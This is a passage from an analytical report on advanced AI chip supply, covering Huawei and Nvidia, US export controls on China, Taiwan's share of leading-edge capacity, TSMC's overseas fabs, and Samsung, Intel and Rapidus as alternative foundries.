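The best argument that older fabs are good enough concerns memory. In the decode stage of inference, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, reads 4 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of a B300, in which case the two chips would offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But Nvidia's Rubin reads 22 terabytes per second, so this parity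 may be brief.

None of this rules out frontier AI on older processes. Blablová and Rahman say that Chinese developers can train and run frontier models on weaker chips, but at a much higher cost. Huang said that China had already passed the threshold of computing power that worried Patel, though he never said that Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's. Patel replied that there was no threshold, because a developer with more computing power can train a better model and run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Chips from older fabs could be good enough for a particular capability and still leave their users behind developers with more computing power.

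### What each side wants from export controls

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious rival. McGuire opposed the decision and argued that Huawei's weakness proved the controls were working. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more new computing power than its own fabs could supply in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

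Huang wanted to sell chips to China. He agreed that American companies should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, but he thought that leaving China would give Huawei the world's second-largest computing market. Chinese developers would then tune their open models for Huawei's hardware, and countries that adopted the models would buy the hardware too. Patel doubted that models were tied so closely to hardware, since Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work, which is easier for a rich laboratory than for most buyers.

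Huang has an obvious commercial interest, and it shows in his argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), complained that Huang's claims conflict, since he said Nvidia's chips are far better than Huawei's but that it would matter little if China got them. Huang told Patel that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have. This explains Huawei's record sales, but it also implies that Chinese companies would be better off with Nvidia's chips, which is McGuire's reason for withholding them.

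Huawei also has products to sell, so Xu's admission that China will lag in process technology is more credible than his claim to have the world's most powerful system. McGuire sells no chips, but he wrote to defend a policy and tended to read unclear evidence in its favour. When China refused Nvidia's weaker H20, he called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips.

China's later behaviour fits neither man's account well. Washington began considering H200 licences in January 2026, but in July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops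 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

If the refusal of the H20 was a bargaining move, it should have ended once a much better chip was on offer. Huang blamed American controls for pushing China towards its own chips, but Beijing held back American chips even after Washington had approved them. Chinese leaders seem willing to give up computing power now to build a domestic industry. They may trust their fabs more than McGuire does, or they may just value independence more.

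American policy has since moved further from Huang's position. BIS (2026), the US agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting American chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November a data centre has needed a licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. As a result, Chinese developers will have to rely more on SMIC, whether or not its chips are good enough.

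### Three unknowns in one product

The factual disagreement comes down to a multiplication:

usable computing power = number of chips × peak performance per chip × share of the peak that users achieve

Peak performance depends partly on the manufacturing process, and the two sides disagree about how much. Huang says new transistors bring a modest gain per generation, while Epoch AI says a twofold density advantage increases Nvidia's other advantages. A fair test would separate what TSMC's process contributes from what Nvidia's designers would achieve on any process.

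Huawei hopes to achieve a higher share of peak performance by making thousands of weak chips work together well. But if Nvidia's customers typically achieved 40% of the peak, even a Huawei system that achieved 100% would do only 2.5 times better per unit of peak performance, far too little to offset a sevenfold or seventeenfold gap between the chips.

The number of chips has no such ceiling, so Huang's argument depends mainly on how many working dies SMIC can make without EUV and how much memory China can obtain for them.

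## Where advanced chips are made and what TSMC is building abroad

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, but published estimates of its share range from about 68% to more than 90%, mainly because analysts count different things. TSMC's plants abroad will slowly reduce that share. As of December 2026, only one of them makes chips advanced enough for AI.

### Counting Taiwan's share

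In December 2023, TrendForce published one of the lower estimates, giving Taiwan 68% of the world's foundry capacity at 16 nm and below. That range includes 14 nm and 12 nm fabs that other countries built years ago. TrendForce put Taiwan's share at nearly 80% for processes that use EUV, a category that excludes those fabs. Estimates around 90% or higher for recent years usually cover only 5 nm and below.

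The most repeated figure for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity, 92%, comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chip companies, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The figure covers capacity below 10 nm in 2019, before any fab had 5 nm in volume production, and South Korea had the other 8%. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by the same two organisations, updated the shares to 69% for Taiwan and 31% for South Korea in 2022.

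The drop from 92% to 69% is suspiciously fast. If both figures are right, South Korea's capacity grew about five times as much as Taiwan's in three years, while TSMC was expanding quickly. Samsung did add capacity, but a change in how the figures were calculated probably explains part of the drop.

| Country or region | Share at 16 nm and below, 2023 (TrendForce) | Share below 10 nm, 2022 (SIA and BCG) | Forecast share below 10 nm, 2032 (SIA and BCG) | Newest process class in volume production, December 2026 |
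|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 68% | 69% | 47% | 2 nm |
| United States | 12% | 0% | 28% | 2 nm (Intel), 4 nm (TSMC) |
| South Korea | 11% | 31% | 9% | 2 nm (Samsung) |
| China | 8% | 0% | 2% | 7 nm (SMIC) |
| Europe | under 1% | 0% | 6% | 3 nm (Intel, in Ireland) |
| Japan | under 1% | 0% | 5% | none below 10 nm |

The US share in the table depends heavily on the definition. The United States had 12% of capacity under the wider definition and none under the narrower one, because its foundries then ran 14 nm and 12 nm lines.

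These figures all measure capacity, so a fab with poor yields counts as much as one with good yields. If Taiwan made 80% of the wafers and 70% of its dies worked, while its rivals made the other 20% and 35% of their dies worked, Taiwan would make 89% of the working dies. Estimates of 80% and nearly 90% can therefore both be correct if one counts wafers and the other counts working dies.

As of December 2026, TSMC runs its 3 nm and 2 nm processes only in Taiwan. Nvidia's Rubin needs the 3 nm process, so none of these shares quite fits the newest AI chips. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief said that 3 nm brought in 30% of wafer revenue and 2 nm another 3%, so a third of TSMC's wafer revenue came from processes it had not yet taken abroad.

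A straight line between the two dates in the SIA and BCG forecast, which runs to 2032, gives Taiwan about 51% of capacity below 10 nm in 2030 and the United States about 22%. The actual shares will move in jumps, since a large fab adds several percentage points at once. The forecast is also out of date, because Intel has since cancelled the German fabs that would have supplied much of Europe's 6% and delayed its Ohio site, while TSMC has expanded its plans in both Arizona and Taiwan. TrendForce's shorter forecast had the United States reaching 17% of capacity at 16 nm and below by 2027. Taiwan's share is likely to fall by 2030, but 51% looks like the low end of the likely range, because TSMC is building more than twice as many plants in Taiwan as abroad.

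### Arizona, fab by fab

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the largest part of its expansion abroad. The table lists the status of each fab. A16 is TSMC's next process after 2 nm, and A14 follows A16.

| Arizona fab | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | running | since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | building finished, machines going in | third quarter of 2027 |
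| Third | 2 nm and A16 | under construction, machines due from September 2027 | by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | site preparation began by July 2026 | no public date |
| Fifth | 2 nm or newer | construction began on 4 December 2026 | no public date |
| Sixth | 2 nm or newer | planned | no public date |
| About four more plants | 2 nm or newer, and packaging | announced in July 2026 | no public date |

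Most of the first fab's output seems to go into phones and other consumer devices. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) cites Apple's statement that the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, so the fab can also make AI dies, though only for the generation before Rubin. AMD (2026) has tested its fifth-generation server CPUs there. These general-purpose processors work alongside AI chips in a data centre.

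The second fab matters more for AI because it will be the first outside Taiwan to run the process that Rubin uses. TSMC finished the building in 2025. In *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, Chen (2026) expected machines to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. By TSMC's October call with investors, engineers were installing them. TSMC had aimed to start volume production in the second half of 2027, and 张 reports that it now expects to do so in the third quarter. Customers will still have to test their designs on the new line before they can rely on it.

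The third fab may reach volume production before its public date. The second fab is expected to take roughly nine to twelve months from the arrival of machines to volume production. If the third takes equally long after its machines arrive in September 2027, it would reach that stage in the summer of 2028. But 2 nm is a harder process, and TSMC could also be allowing for delays.

TSMC's plans beyond the third fab are less definite. When an analyst asked for a timetable on the company's July call, Wei said the company had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on customer demand.

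Sources also disagree about how many plants the site will have. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) counts ten fabs and two packaging plants. TSMC lists six fabs and two packaging plants under way or planned in detail, plus "several more" fabs and further packaging plants. Wei told investors there would be "probably additional four or more" plants, and agreed that this number included packaging. All three accounts fit a total of about twelve plants, but if some of the additional four are for packaging, Arizona will have eight or nine fabs rather than ten.

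### How many wafers Arizona makes

Published figures for Arizona's capacity range from 20,000 to more than 100,000 wafer starts per month. They describe different plans, and none measures current output. When TSMC announced the project in 2020, it planned one fab with a capacity of 20,000. In 2022 it planned two fabs that would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. The 100,000 figure is for the full future site, which Wei called a "Gigafab cluster" in October 2025. *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, a news report reposted on SemiWiki, defines the term as a group of fabs that can make at least 100,000 wafers a month, each 300 millimetres in diameter. TSMC itself says only that the site will make "tens of thousands" a month.

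Apple's number provides a rough check on the fab's capacity. If an average Apple chip had an area of 1 square centimetre and the fab had 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would yield about 580 working chips. A hundred million chips a year would take about 14,000 wafers a month. With chips half that size, Apple would need fewer than 7,000. Both results are consistent with a fab that makes around 20,000 wafers a month and has Apple as its largest customer. If the fab made 50,000, other customers would have to take most of them.

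If that leaves 5,000 wafers a month for Blackwell, Arizona could supply the dies for about 840,000 GPUs a year, or roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents. This assumes the same defect rate and excludes incomplete dies at the wafer's edge, so each wafer yields about 29 working dies of the largest size, enough for 14 GPUs. This is a useful reserve, and in an emergency the US government could try to enlarge it by taking capacity from Apple. But the dies would still need memory and packaging, and the fab's output would be a small part of what the industry now uses. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

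### Yield and cost

The evidence on yield is favourable but comes from interested parties. The Arizona Commerce Authority, which exists to attract investment to the state, says that the first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC's American business, told a webinar in 2024 that early yields were about four percentage points better than at similar plants in Taiwan. Chen reports that the fab now contributes to TSMC's profits, which would be hard with poor yields. But TSMC had already run this 4 nm process for years in Taiwan, so success with it is only moderate evidence for the second and third fabs, which will use newer processes.

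Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in Arizona vary. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer there cost less than 10% more than in Taiwan, because machines make up more than two-thirds of the cost and their price is about the same everywhere. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that year that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more. TSMC doesn't publish a cost per wafer, but it expects the growth of its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and by 3 to 4 later.

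The margin figures imply a much higher premium than Hutcheson's. TSMC's production costs are about 30% of its revenue. If overseas fabs brought in 10% of sales at Taiwanese prices, a loss of 2.5 points would mean that their costs were about 80% higher:

extra cost = 0.025 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30) ≈ 0.83

The two estimates can both be right. Hutcheson compared the cost of processing a wafer once a fab is running, while TSMC's margin also reflects the cost of fabs that are half empty or still hiring, and of older-process plants in Japan and Germany. Su's figure is the price a customer pays, which need not cover the full cost because TSMC can absorb part of it.

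Even a 20% premium, the high end of Su's range, matters little for AI chips. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 14 GPUs, the silicon in each GPU costs about $1,400, and the premium adds less than $300 to a product that sells for around $40,000. A phone maker, which sells a cheaper product on a thinner margin, has more reason to object. A better explanation than cost for why AI companies have not moved more of their orders to Arizona is that it has had just one fab, which does not run the process that the newest chips need.

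### The $100 billion of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab and opened a second campus to the south of the first. President Trump attended the ceremony, where Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion. Trump said this took the total to $365 billion.

A TSMC spokesperson told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July, which was already part of the $265 billion total. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) also quotes an email in which the company said its official investment "remains US$265 billion." When asked about the difference, a White House official repeated the $365 billion figure.

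TSMC's written announcement, as carried in Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026), calls the expansion a "multi-hundred-billion-dollar" project and gives no new sum. It describes a 2,000-acre site that will run processes from 4 nm to A14, with packaging on site, and projects 18,000 jobs at the plants. Taiwanese coverage, including 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026), also gave $265 billion. TSMC's figure is the one to use because the company is spending the money and answers to shareholders for what it says about it.

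TSMC's commitment to the project was $12 billion in 2020 and had reached $65 billion by 2024. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. These totals are a poor guide to how much has been built, because TSMC can spread the spending over many years or slow it if demand falls.

### What 30% of TSMC's newest capacity means

TSMC plans to have 30% of its own capacity at 2 nm and newer in Arizona once it has completed all the fabs it has announced there. The first two Arizona fabs don't count towards this share because they are for 4 nm and 3 nm chips. The share is therefore zero in December 2026 and will stay at zero until the third fab opens.

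The 30% figure has no date, but it depends on several fabs that have no schedule, which puts it in the 2030s. Even then, TSMC would make about 2.3 wafers on its newest processes in Taiwan for each one it makes in Arizona.

The percentage has also stayed the same while the plan has grown. The Tribune's *TSMC accelerates US expansion, eyes Arizona as global semiconductor hub* reported Wei's figure of around 30% in July 2025, when the plan was for $165 billion and six fabs. A year later the state of Arizona gave the same 30% for $265 billion and ten. Four of the original six fabs were for 2 nm or newer processes, so four more of the same size would double that capacity. With no change to TSMC's plans for Taiwan, Arizona's share would have risen to about 46%:

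60 ÷ (60 + 70) ≈ 0.46

If 30% is still right, TSMC must be planning to roughly double its newest capacity in Taiwan as well, which would fit the 13 plants it is building there. Officials may also have reused an old number. In either case, a larger sum for Arizona doesn't by itself mean less dependence on Taiwan.

TSMC is also considering Texas. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), the Terafab project that Wei is discussing with Musk would be there. 张 adds that, separately from those talks, TSMC has sent a team to assess the state for its own expansion. A new site would start several years behind Phoenix, where TSMC already has staff, suppliers and a working fab.

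### Kumamoto and Dresden

Japan will be the second place outside Taiwan where TSMC makes 3 nm chips. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto has made chips on much older processes since the end of 2024, mainly for cameras and cars. TSMC planned the second fab for processes of around 6 nm but switched to 3 nm as demand for AI chips grew. Focus Taiwan reports that production should start in 2028 and that Taiwan's government has approved the change.

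The Kumamoto decision is part of an unusual effort to add 3 nm capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) cites Wei's explanation that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned level. For 3 nm, however, it is building one new fab each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and in October it added another in Taiwan. The two Taiwanese fabs are due in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm production, which is faster than building a fab.

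By the end of 2028, TSMC should be making 3 nm chips in three countries. Arizona and Kumamoto could give AI companies a real second source for chips like Rubin. But most of the capacity will still be in Taiwan, where TSMC already has large 3 nm fabs. Nvidia's newest chips may also have moved to a later process by then. Kumamoto is closer to Taiwan than Arizona is, so a war that closed nearby sea and air routes could disrupt its supplies.

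TSMC's plant in Dresden, Germany, will make automotive and industrial chips on older processes and adds nothing to the supply of AI chips.

### How far overseas fabs must trail Taiwan's

Taiwan's government limits how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs can be. For years officials applied a rule called "N-1," which required a process abroad to be at least one generation behind the newest at home. In late 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister responsible for science and technology, described a stricter "N-2" rule that requires a gap of two generations. An amendment to Taiwan's Industrial Innovation Act, passed that year, gives the government clearer power to refuse overseas investments that would harm national security.

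How strict the N-2 rule is depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's newest process in volume production is 2 nm, so a strict reading would allow 4 nm or 5 nm abroad, but not 3 nm. Arizona's second fab, due to start making 3 nm chips in 2027, complies only if A16 counts as a separate generation, which would put 3 nm two generations behind. The same condition applies to Arizona's third fab if it starts 2 nm production in 2028, the year TSMC plans to start A14 in Taiwan. Kumamoto's 3 nm fab, also due in 2028, complies whether or not A16 counts, which may have made it easier to approve.

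A14 is harder to reconcile with a two-generation rule. TSMC's December announcement includes it among the processes for Arizona, and AMD plans to use it there. Under the rule, TSMC would first have to bring two newer processes into production in Taiwan, which probably won't happen before the early 2030s. Neither company has given a date for A14 in Arizona, so their plans don't yet conflict with the rule.

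In practice, Arizona's lag behind Taiwan ranges from about two and a half to almost five years. TSMC began 3 nm production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before its target for Arizona. It began 2 nm production in Taiwan at the end of 2025, so the third Arizona fab would trail by about two and a half years if it opened in mid-2028, or about four if it opened at the end of the decade.

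This delay hurts AI companies less than phone makers. Apple uses a new process almost as soon as it is available, but Rubin went into volume production about three years after TSMC's 3 nm process did. If Arizona starts making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, it will be almost five years behind Taiwan's first 3 nm wafers but only about a year and a half behind the start of Rubin production. A rule that keeps Arizona two generations behind would therefore still let it make AI chips that developers want, as long as AI designers keep waiting for processes to mature. AI companies may stop waiting as they become TSMC's most important customers.

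### Subsidies, tariffs and the trade deal

The United States has used both payments and threats to bring TSMC to Arizona. The payments started with the CHIPS Act, under which the government offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants in April 2024 (Arizona Commerce Authority, *TSMC Arizona and US Department of Commerce announce up to $6.6 billion*). It finalized the award that November, along with up to $5 billion in loans. The grant was about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend on three fabs.

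The CHIPS Act's tax credit is now worth far more than the grant. It originally let companies deduct 25% of the cost of a chip plant and its machines from their taxes or receive that amount as a payment. In 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35% for equipment that enters service from 2026. If all of the $100 billion announced in July qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion, more than five times the grant. To qualify, construction still has to begin by the end of 2026, the Act's original deadline. This may help explain why TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab in December, when two earlier ones were unfinished and the new one had no production date.

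The United States is using the threat of tariffs to push chipmakers to build there. In January 2026 Trump placed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips but exempted those meant for American data centres, so it had little effect on companies building computing capacity in the United States. He held off on a much broader chip tariff. A trade agreement with Taiwan, reached the same month, cut the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and made relief from any broad chip tariff depend on building in America.

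The duty-free allowance of 1.5 times completed American capacity would be generous for TSMC. Once finished, an Arizona site with 100,000 wafer starts per month would allow TSMC to import another 150,000 wafers a month duty-free. Only imports above that amount would give it a reason to move more production to the United States, so the quota rewards TSMC for building what it has already announced and puts limited pressure on it to build more.

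It is also unclear how much of the investment would have happened without the deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in January that the promised $250 billion included the $100 billion TSMC had pledged in 2025. If the July pledge also counts, TSMC alone accounts for $200 billion, or 80% of the total, and it pledged half of that before the agreement. AI demand would probably have led TSMC to build much of this capacity somewhere. American policy seems to have influenced where TSMC builds more than how much. Wei attributed the July decision to both strong demand from American customers and support from federal, state and city governments.

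## Samsung, Intel and Rapidus as alternatives to TSMC

If TSMC stopped production, AI companies could turn to three other companies for advanced chips. Samsung and Intel already run 2 nm-class processes in volume. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, plans to start in 2027. The table compares them with TSMC as of December 2026.

| | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
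| Newest process in volume production | 2 nm | 2 nm | 18A | none |
| Density, millions of transistors per mm² | about 313 | about 231 | about 238 | – |
| Latest reported yield | not published | about 55% | 70% | – |
| Planned capacity of the main new site, wafers per month | 100,000 (Arizona) | 50,000 (Texas) | about 40,000 (Arizona) | about 25,000 (Hokkaido) |
| Outside customers for the newest process | Apple, AMD and others | Tesla, Preferred Networks | Socionext and one unnamed company | none in volume |

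TechInsights estimated these densities in early 2025 for the most compact version of each process. By its estimates, Samsung's and Intel's processes are much less dense than TSMC's 2 nm process but slightly denser than the 3 nm process Nvidia uses for Rubin, which Epoch AI puts at 224 million transistors per square millimetre. Both companies could therefore fit roughly as many transistors on a die as the best AI chips of 2026 have, but it is much less certain that they could make enough working dies.

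### Samsung

Samsung's main foundry fabs are in South Korea, at Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Giheung. Samsung began 2 nm production there in 2025 with its own phone processor, the Exynos 2600. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, the yield was still near 55% in April 2026, and Samsung could make enough of the processors for only a quarter to a third of its Galaxy S26 phones. The 55% is an outside estimate, and others differ.

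Samsung's foundry business is much smaller than TSMC's, with about $3.2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 against nearly $36 billion, but it has more spare capacity. Samsung used about half of its foundry capacity in late 2024 and roughly 80% in early 2026. These figures cover old processes as well as new ones, so the idle lines may not be the ones AI companies need.

Samsung's largest addition will be at Taylor, Texas. Construction stalled in 2024 for lack of customers, and the first machines arrived only in April 2026. Reports disagree about whether the fab is now running. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported production starting ahead of schedule in September, but Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* reported in November that even trial operations were still a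 month away. Both emphasize Tesla's chips, and the later report fits better with Samsung's own target of mass production in 2027. The site has room for up to ten more fabs, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce.

Tesla is the main customer for Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract, running to 2033, for a chip called AI6 that will go into its cars and robots. Mark LaPedus's *6 Questions & Answers About Samsung-Tesla Foundry Deal* quotes Elon Musk as saying that the fab would be "dedicated" to this chip. But the contract alone would use only a fifth of the fab's planned capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung has cut its price for a 2 nm wafer to around $20,000, and at that price $16.5 billion buys 825,000 wafers, or just under 10,000 a month from 2027 to 2033. Musk has said he expects to order much more than the minimum, but there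 should still be room for other customers.

Samsung's contract with Tesla is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, called it a vote of confidence but thought it reflected Tesla's need for American capacity, and did not take it as a sign that Samsung had solved its process problems. The AI6 chip has since been delayed by about six months because an engineering run on the 2 nm line was late.

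Samsung has one important order from Nvidia, the leading AI chip company. Samsung reportedly makes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip based on technology licensed from the start-up Groq, on its 4 nm process. The chip keeps a model's weights in fast memory on the computing die, so it needs no HBM. But each chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so a model with 70 gigabytes of weights would need at least 140 of them. Nvidia sells the chip to work alongside its GPUs in the decode stage, so it adds to the supply of inference computing without replacing the chips that TSMC makes.

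Samsung may win more orders. Lee (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, reported in December that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung because TSMC's 2 nm lines were full. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, mentions possible orders from Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU. These orders would be a much better test of Samsung's process than Tesla's, because these buyers can also get chips from TSMC. Samsung has delayed production on its next process, 1.4 nm, from 2027 to 2029.

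### Intel

Intel's newest process is 18A, named for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm. Its main 18A plant is Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, near TSMC's site. The fab became fully operational in 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Intel reports third-quarter 2025 financial results*, and press reports put its full capacity at about 40,000 wafers a month. The process supplies power through wires on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signals. TechInsights expected 18A to be faster than TSMC's 2 nm process despite its lower density.

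Intel already has a working 2 nm-class fab, which TSMC will not have in Arizona before 2028, but nearly all of the fab's output goes into Intel's own processors. Tan and Zinsner's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) reports $5.8 billion of foundry revenue for the second quarter, of which outside customers paid $293 million, or 5%. It also reports that demand for Intel's processors exceeded what its fabs could supply. An AI company that wanted 18A wafers in an emergency would take them from server processors, which AI data centres also need.

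Intel's statements about 18A's yield are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 Zinsner told investors that yields were "adequate to address supply" but too low for good margins, Tom's Hardware reported. He expected them to meet Intel's cost goals by the end of 2026 and reach an industry-standard level in 2027. Some wafers yielded far fewer working chips than others, which made output difficult to plan. By May 2026 chief executive Lip-Bu Tan was describing gains of 7% to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026).

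In November Tan put the yield at 70%, but Rojas (2026) notes in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that he did not say what kind of yield he meant. If yields rose by 7.5% a month from May to November, they started at about 45%. Analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc had already estimated 55% in the summer of 2025. In July 2026 TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) reported a figure of 85% attributed to the same bank, along with rumoured orders from AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI. Tan had good reason to quote the higher number if it was right, so 70% is the more reliable figure. It suggests that Intel is roughly on Zinsner's schedule.

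Intel said in July that it had halved the cost of its main 18A laptop processor since January. Its foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*), slightly less than in the second.

The customer that Tan announced in November will use 18A-P, an improved version of 18A that Intel says is 9% faster at the same power or uses 18% less power at the same speed (Wedelek, 2026, *Intel Foundry chwali się pozyskaniem klienta dla litografii 18A-P*). Intel has not named the company or said how many chips it will buy. Tan called it the first 18A customer, although the Japanese designer Socionext had said in August that it would use 18A-P (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Microsoft and Amazon had announced plans for 18A chips in 2024. It seems hard to predict from such announcements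 how many wafers a customer will eventually order. Microsoft's separate agreement to use Intel's packaging is not part of the 18A-P deal (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*).

Intel hopes to win larger customers with its next process, 14A. It plans small trial batches for its own products in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. Its finance chief said defects were falling at a rate Intel had not seen since its 22 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. That would be encouraging if it holds, since Intel led the industry when it introduced 22 nm in 2011.

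Outside the United States, Intel makes 3 nm-class chips in Leixlip, Ireland, and chips on an older process in Kiryat Gat, Israel. The Israeli plant, Fab 28, runs Intel 7, which has about the same density as TSMC's 7 nm process and doesn't use EUV. Intel has used Intel 7 to make server processors with dies of about 760 square millimetres, so a company with enough experience can make very large dies with DUV alone.

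An explosion at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel killed two workers on 14 October, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*. The fab closed for two weeks, and Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* put the cost at $600 million and the disruption to server chips at six months. A short closure can evidently affect supply for much longer, partly because wafers spend months in a fab. Intel has restarted work on a second fab next door after a two-year freeze, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Intel возобновил работы по строительству нового завода в Кирьят-Гате* (2026).

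### What these yields would mean for AI chips

The processors that Samsung and Intel make on these processes are small, so suppose that the 55% and 70% yields are both for a die of 1 square centimetre. If defects land at random, the yield of a larger die is

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(ratio of areas)

For a die four times as large, a yield of 70% becomes 0.7⁴, or 24%. The 80% in the last row is an illustrative figure for a more mature process. TSMC does not publish its yields.

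| Yield at 1 cm² | Yield at 4 cm² | Working dies per wafer at 4 cm² | Yield at 8 cm² | Working dies per wafer at 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (Samsung 2 nm) | 9% | 16 | under 1% | fewer than 1 |
| 70% (Intel 18A) | 24% | 42 | 6% | 5 |
| 80% (illustrative) | 41% | 72 | 17% | 15 |

The real numbers would be better, because defects cluster and designers include spare circuits. But the table helps explain why Samsung's discount attracts phone companies more than AI companies. Its $20,000 wafer is about a third cheaper than TSMC's. If TSMC's yield were 80%, a working phone-sized die would cost about the same from either company, but a working 4 cm² die would cost about $1,250 from Samsung and $420 from TSMC.

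An AI company with no other source could afford that. Four such dies have the silicon area of a Blackwell GPU, and the extra cost would be around $3,300 on a product that sells for about $40,000. Even at a 9% yield, a full Taylor fab making 50,000 wafers a month would produce 800,000 working dies, enough for 200,000 four-die chips a month. Poor yield alone therefore doesn't rule out Samsung as a fallback. The larger problems are that Taylor is not yet in mass production and that nobody has designed those chips for it.

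### Rapidus and Terafab

Rapidus is the most ambitious of the three but has achieved the least so far. Its fab in Chitose, on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, uses 2 nm technology that Rapidus developed with IBM. A pilot line started in April 2025 and produced working transistors by July. Rapidus aims to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. According to press reports, it plans an initial capacity of about 6,000 wafers a month, rising to 25,000 about a year later.

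Rapidus has never made a commercial chip, and making a working transistor is much easier than making a working die with billions of them. Samsung had trouble with 2 nm despite decades of experience. Rapidus hopes to learn faster by processing wafers one at a time at every step, where other fabs handle many in batches. Engineers then get results from each wafer sooner and can correct the recipe more often, which could improve yield, but the approach is unproven at volume. The Japanese government has paid for most of the project, so Rapidus can probably survive a slow start. Its known partners, such as the AI chip designer Tenstorrent, buy few chips compared with Nvidia or Google. Rapidus is best treated as a possible source for the end of the decade.

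Elon Musk's Terafab is further away still. It has led to negotiations with TSMC but has not produced any chips.

### One phone chip from two foundries

Density and yield don't show how well a finished chip runs. The cleanest comparison between foundries comes from Qualcomm, the American company whose Snapdragon processors run many Android phones. In late 2021 it released the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, made on Samsung's 4 nm process. In May 2022 it released the 8+ Gen 1, which had the same processor cores and graphics design but was made on TSMC's 4 nm process.

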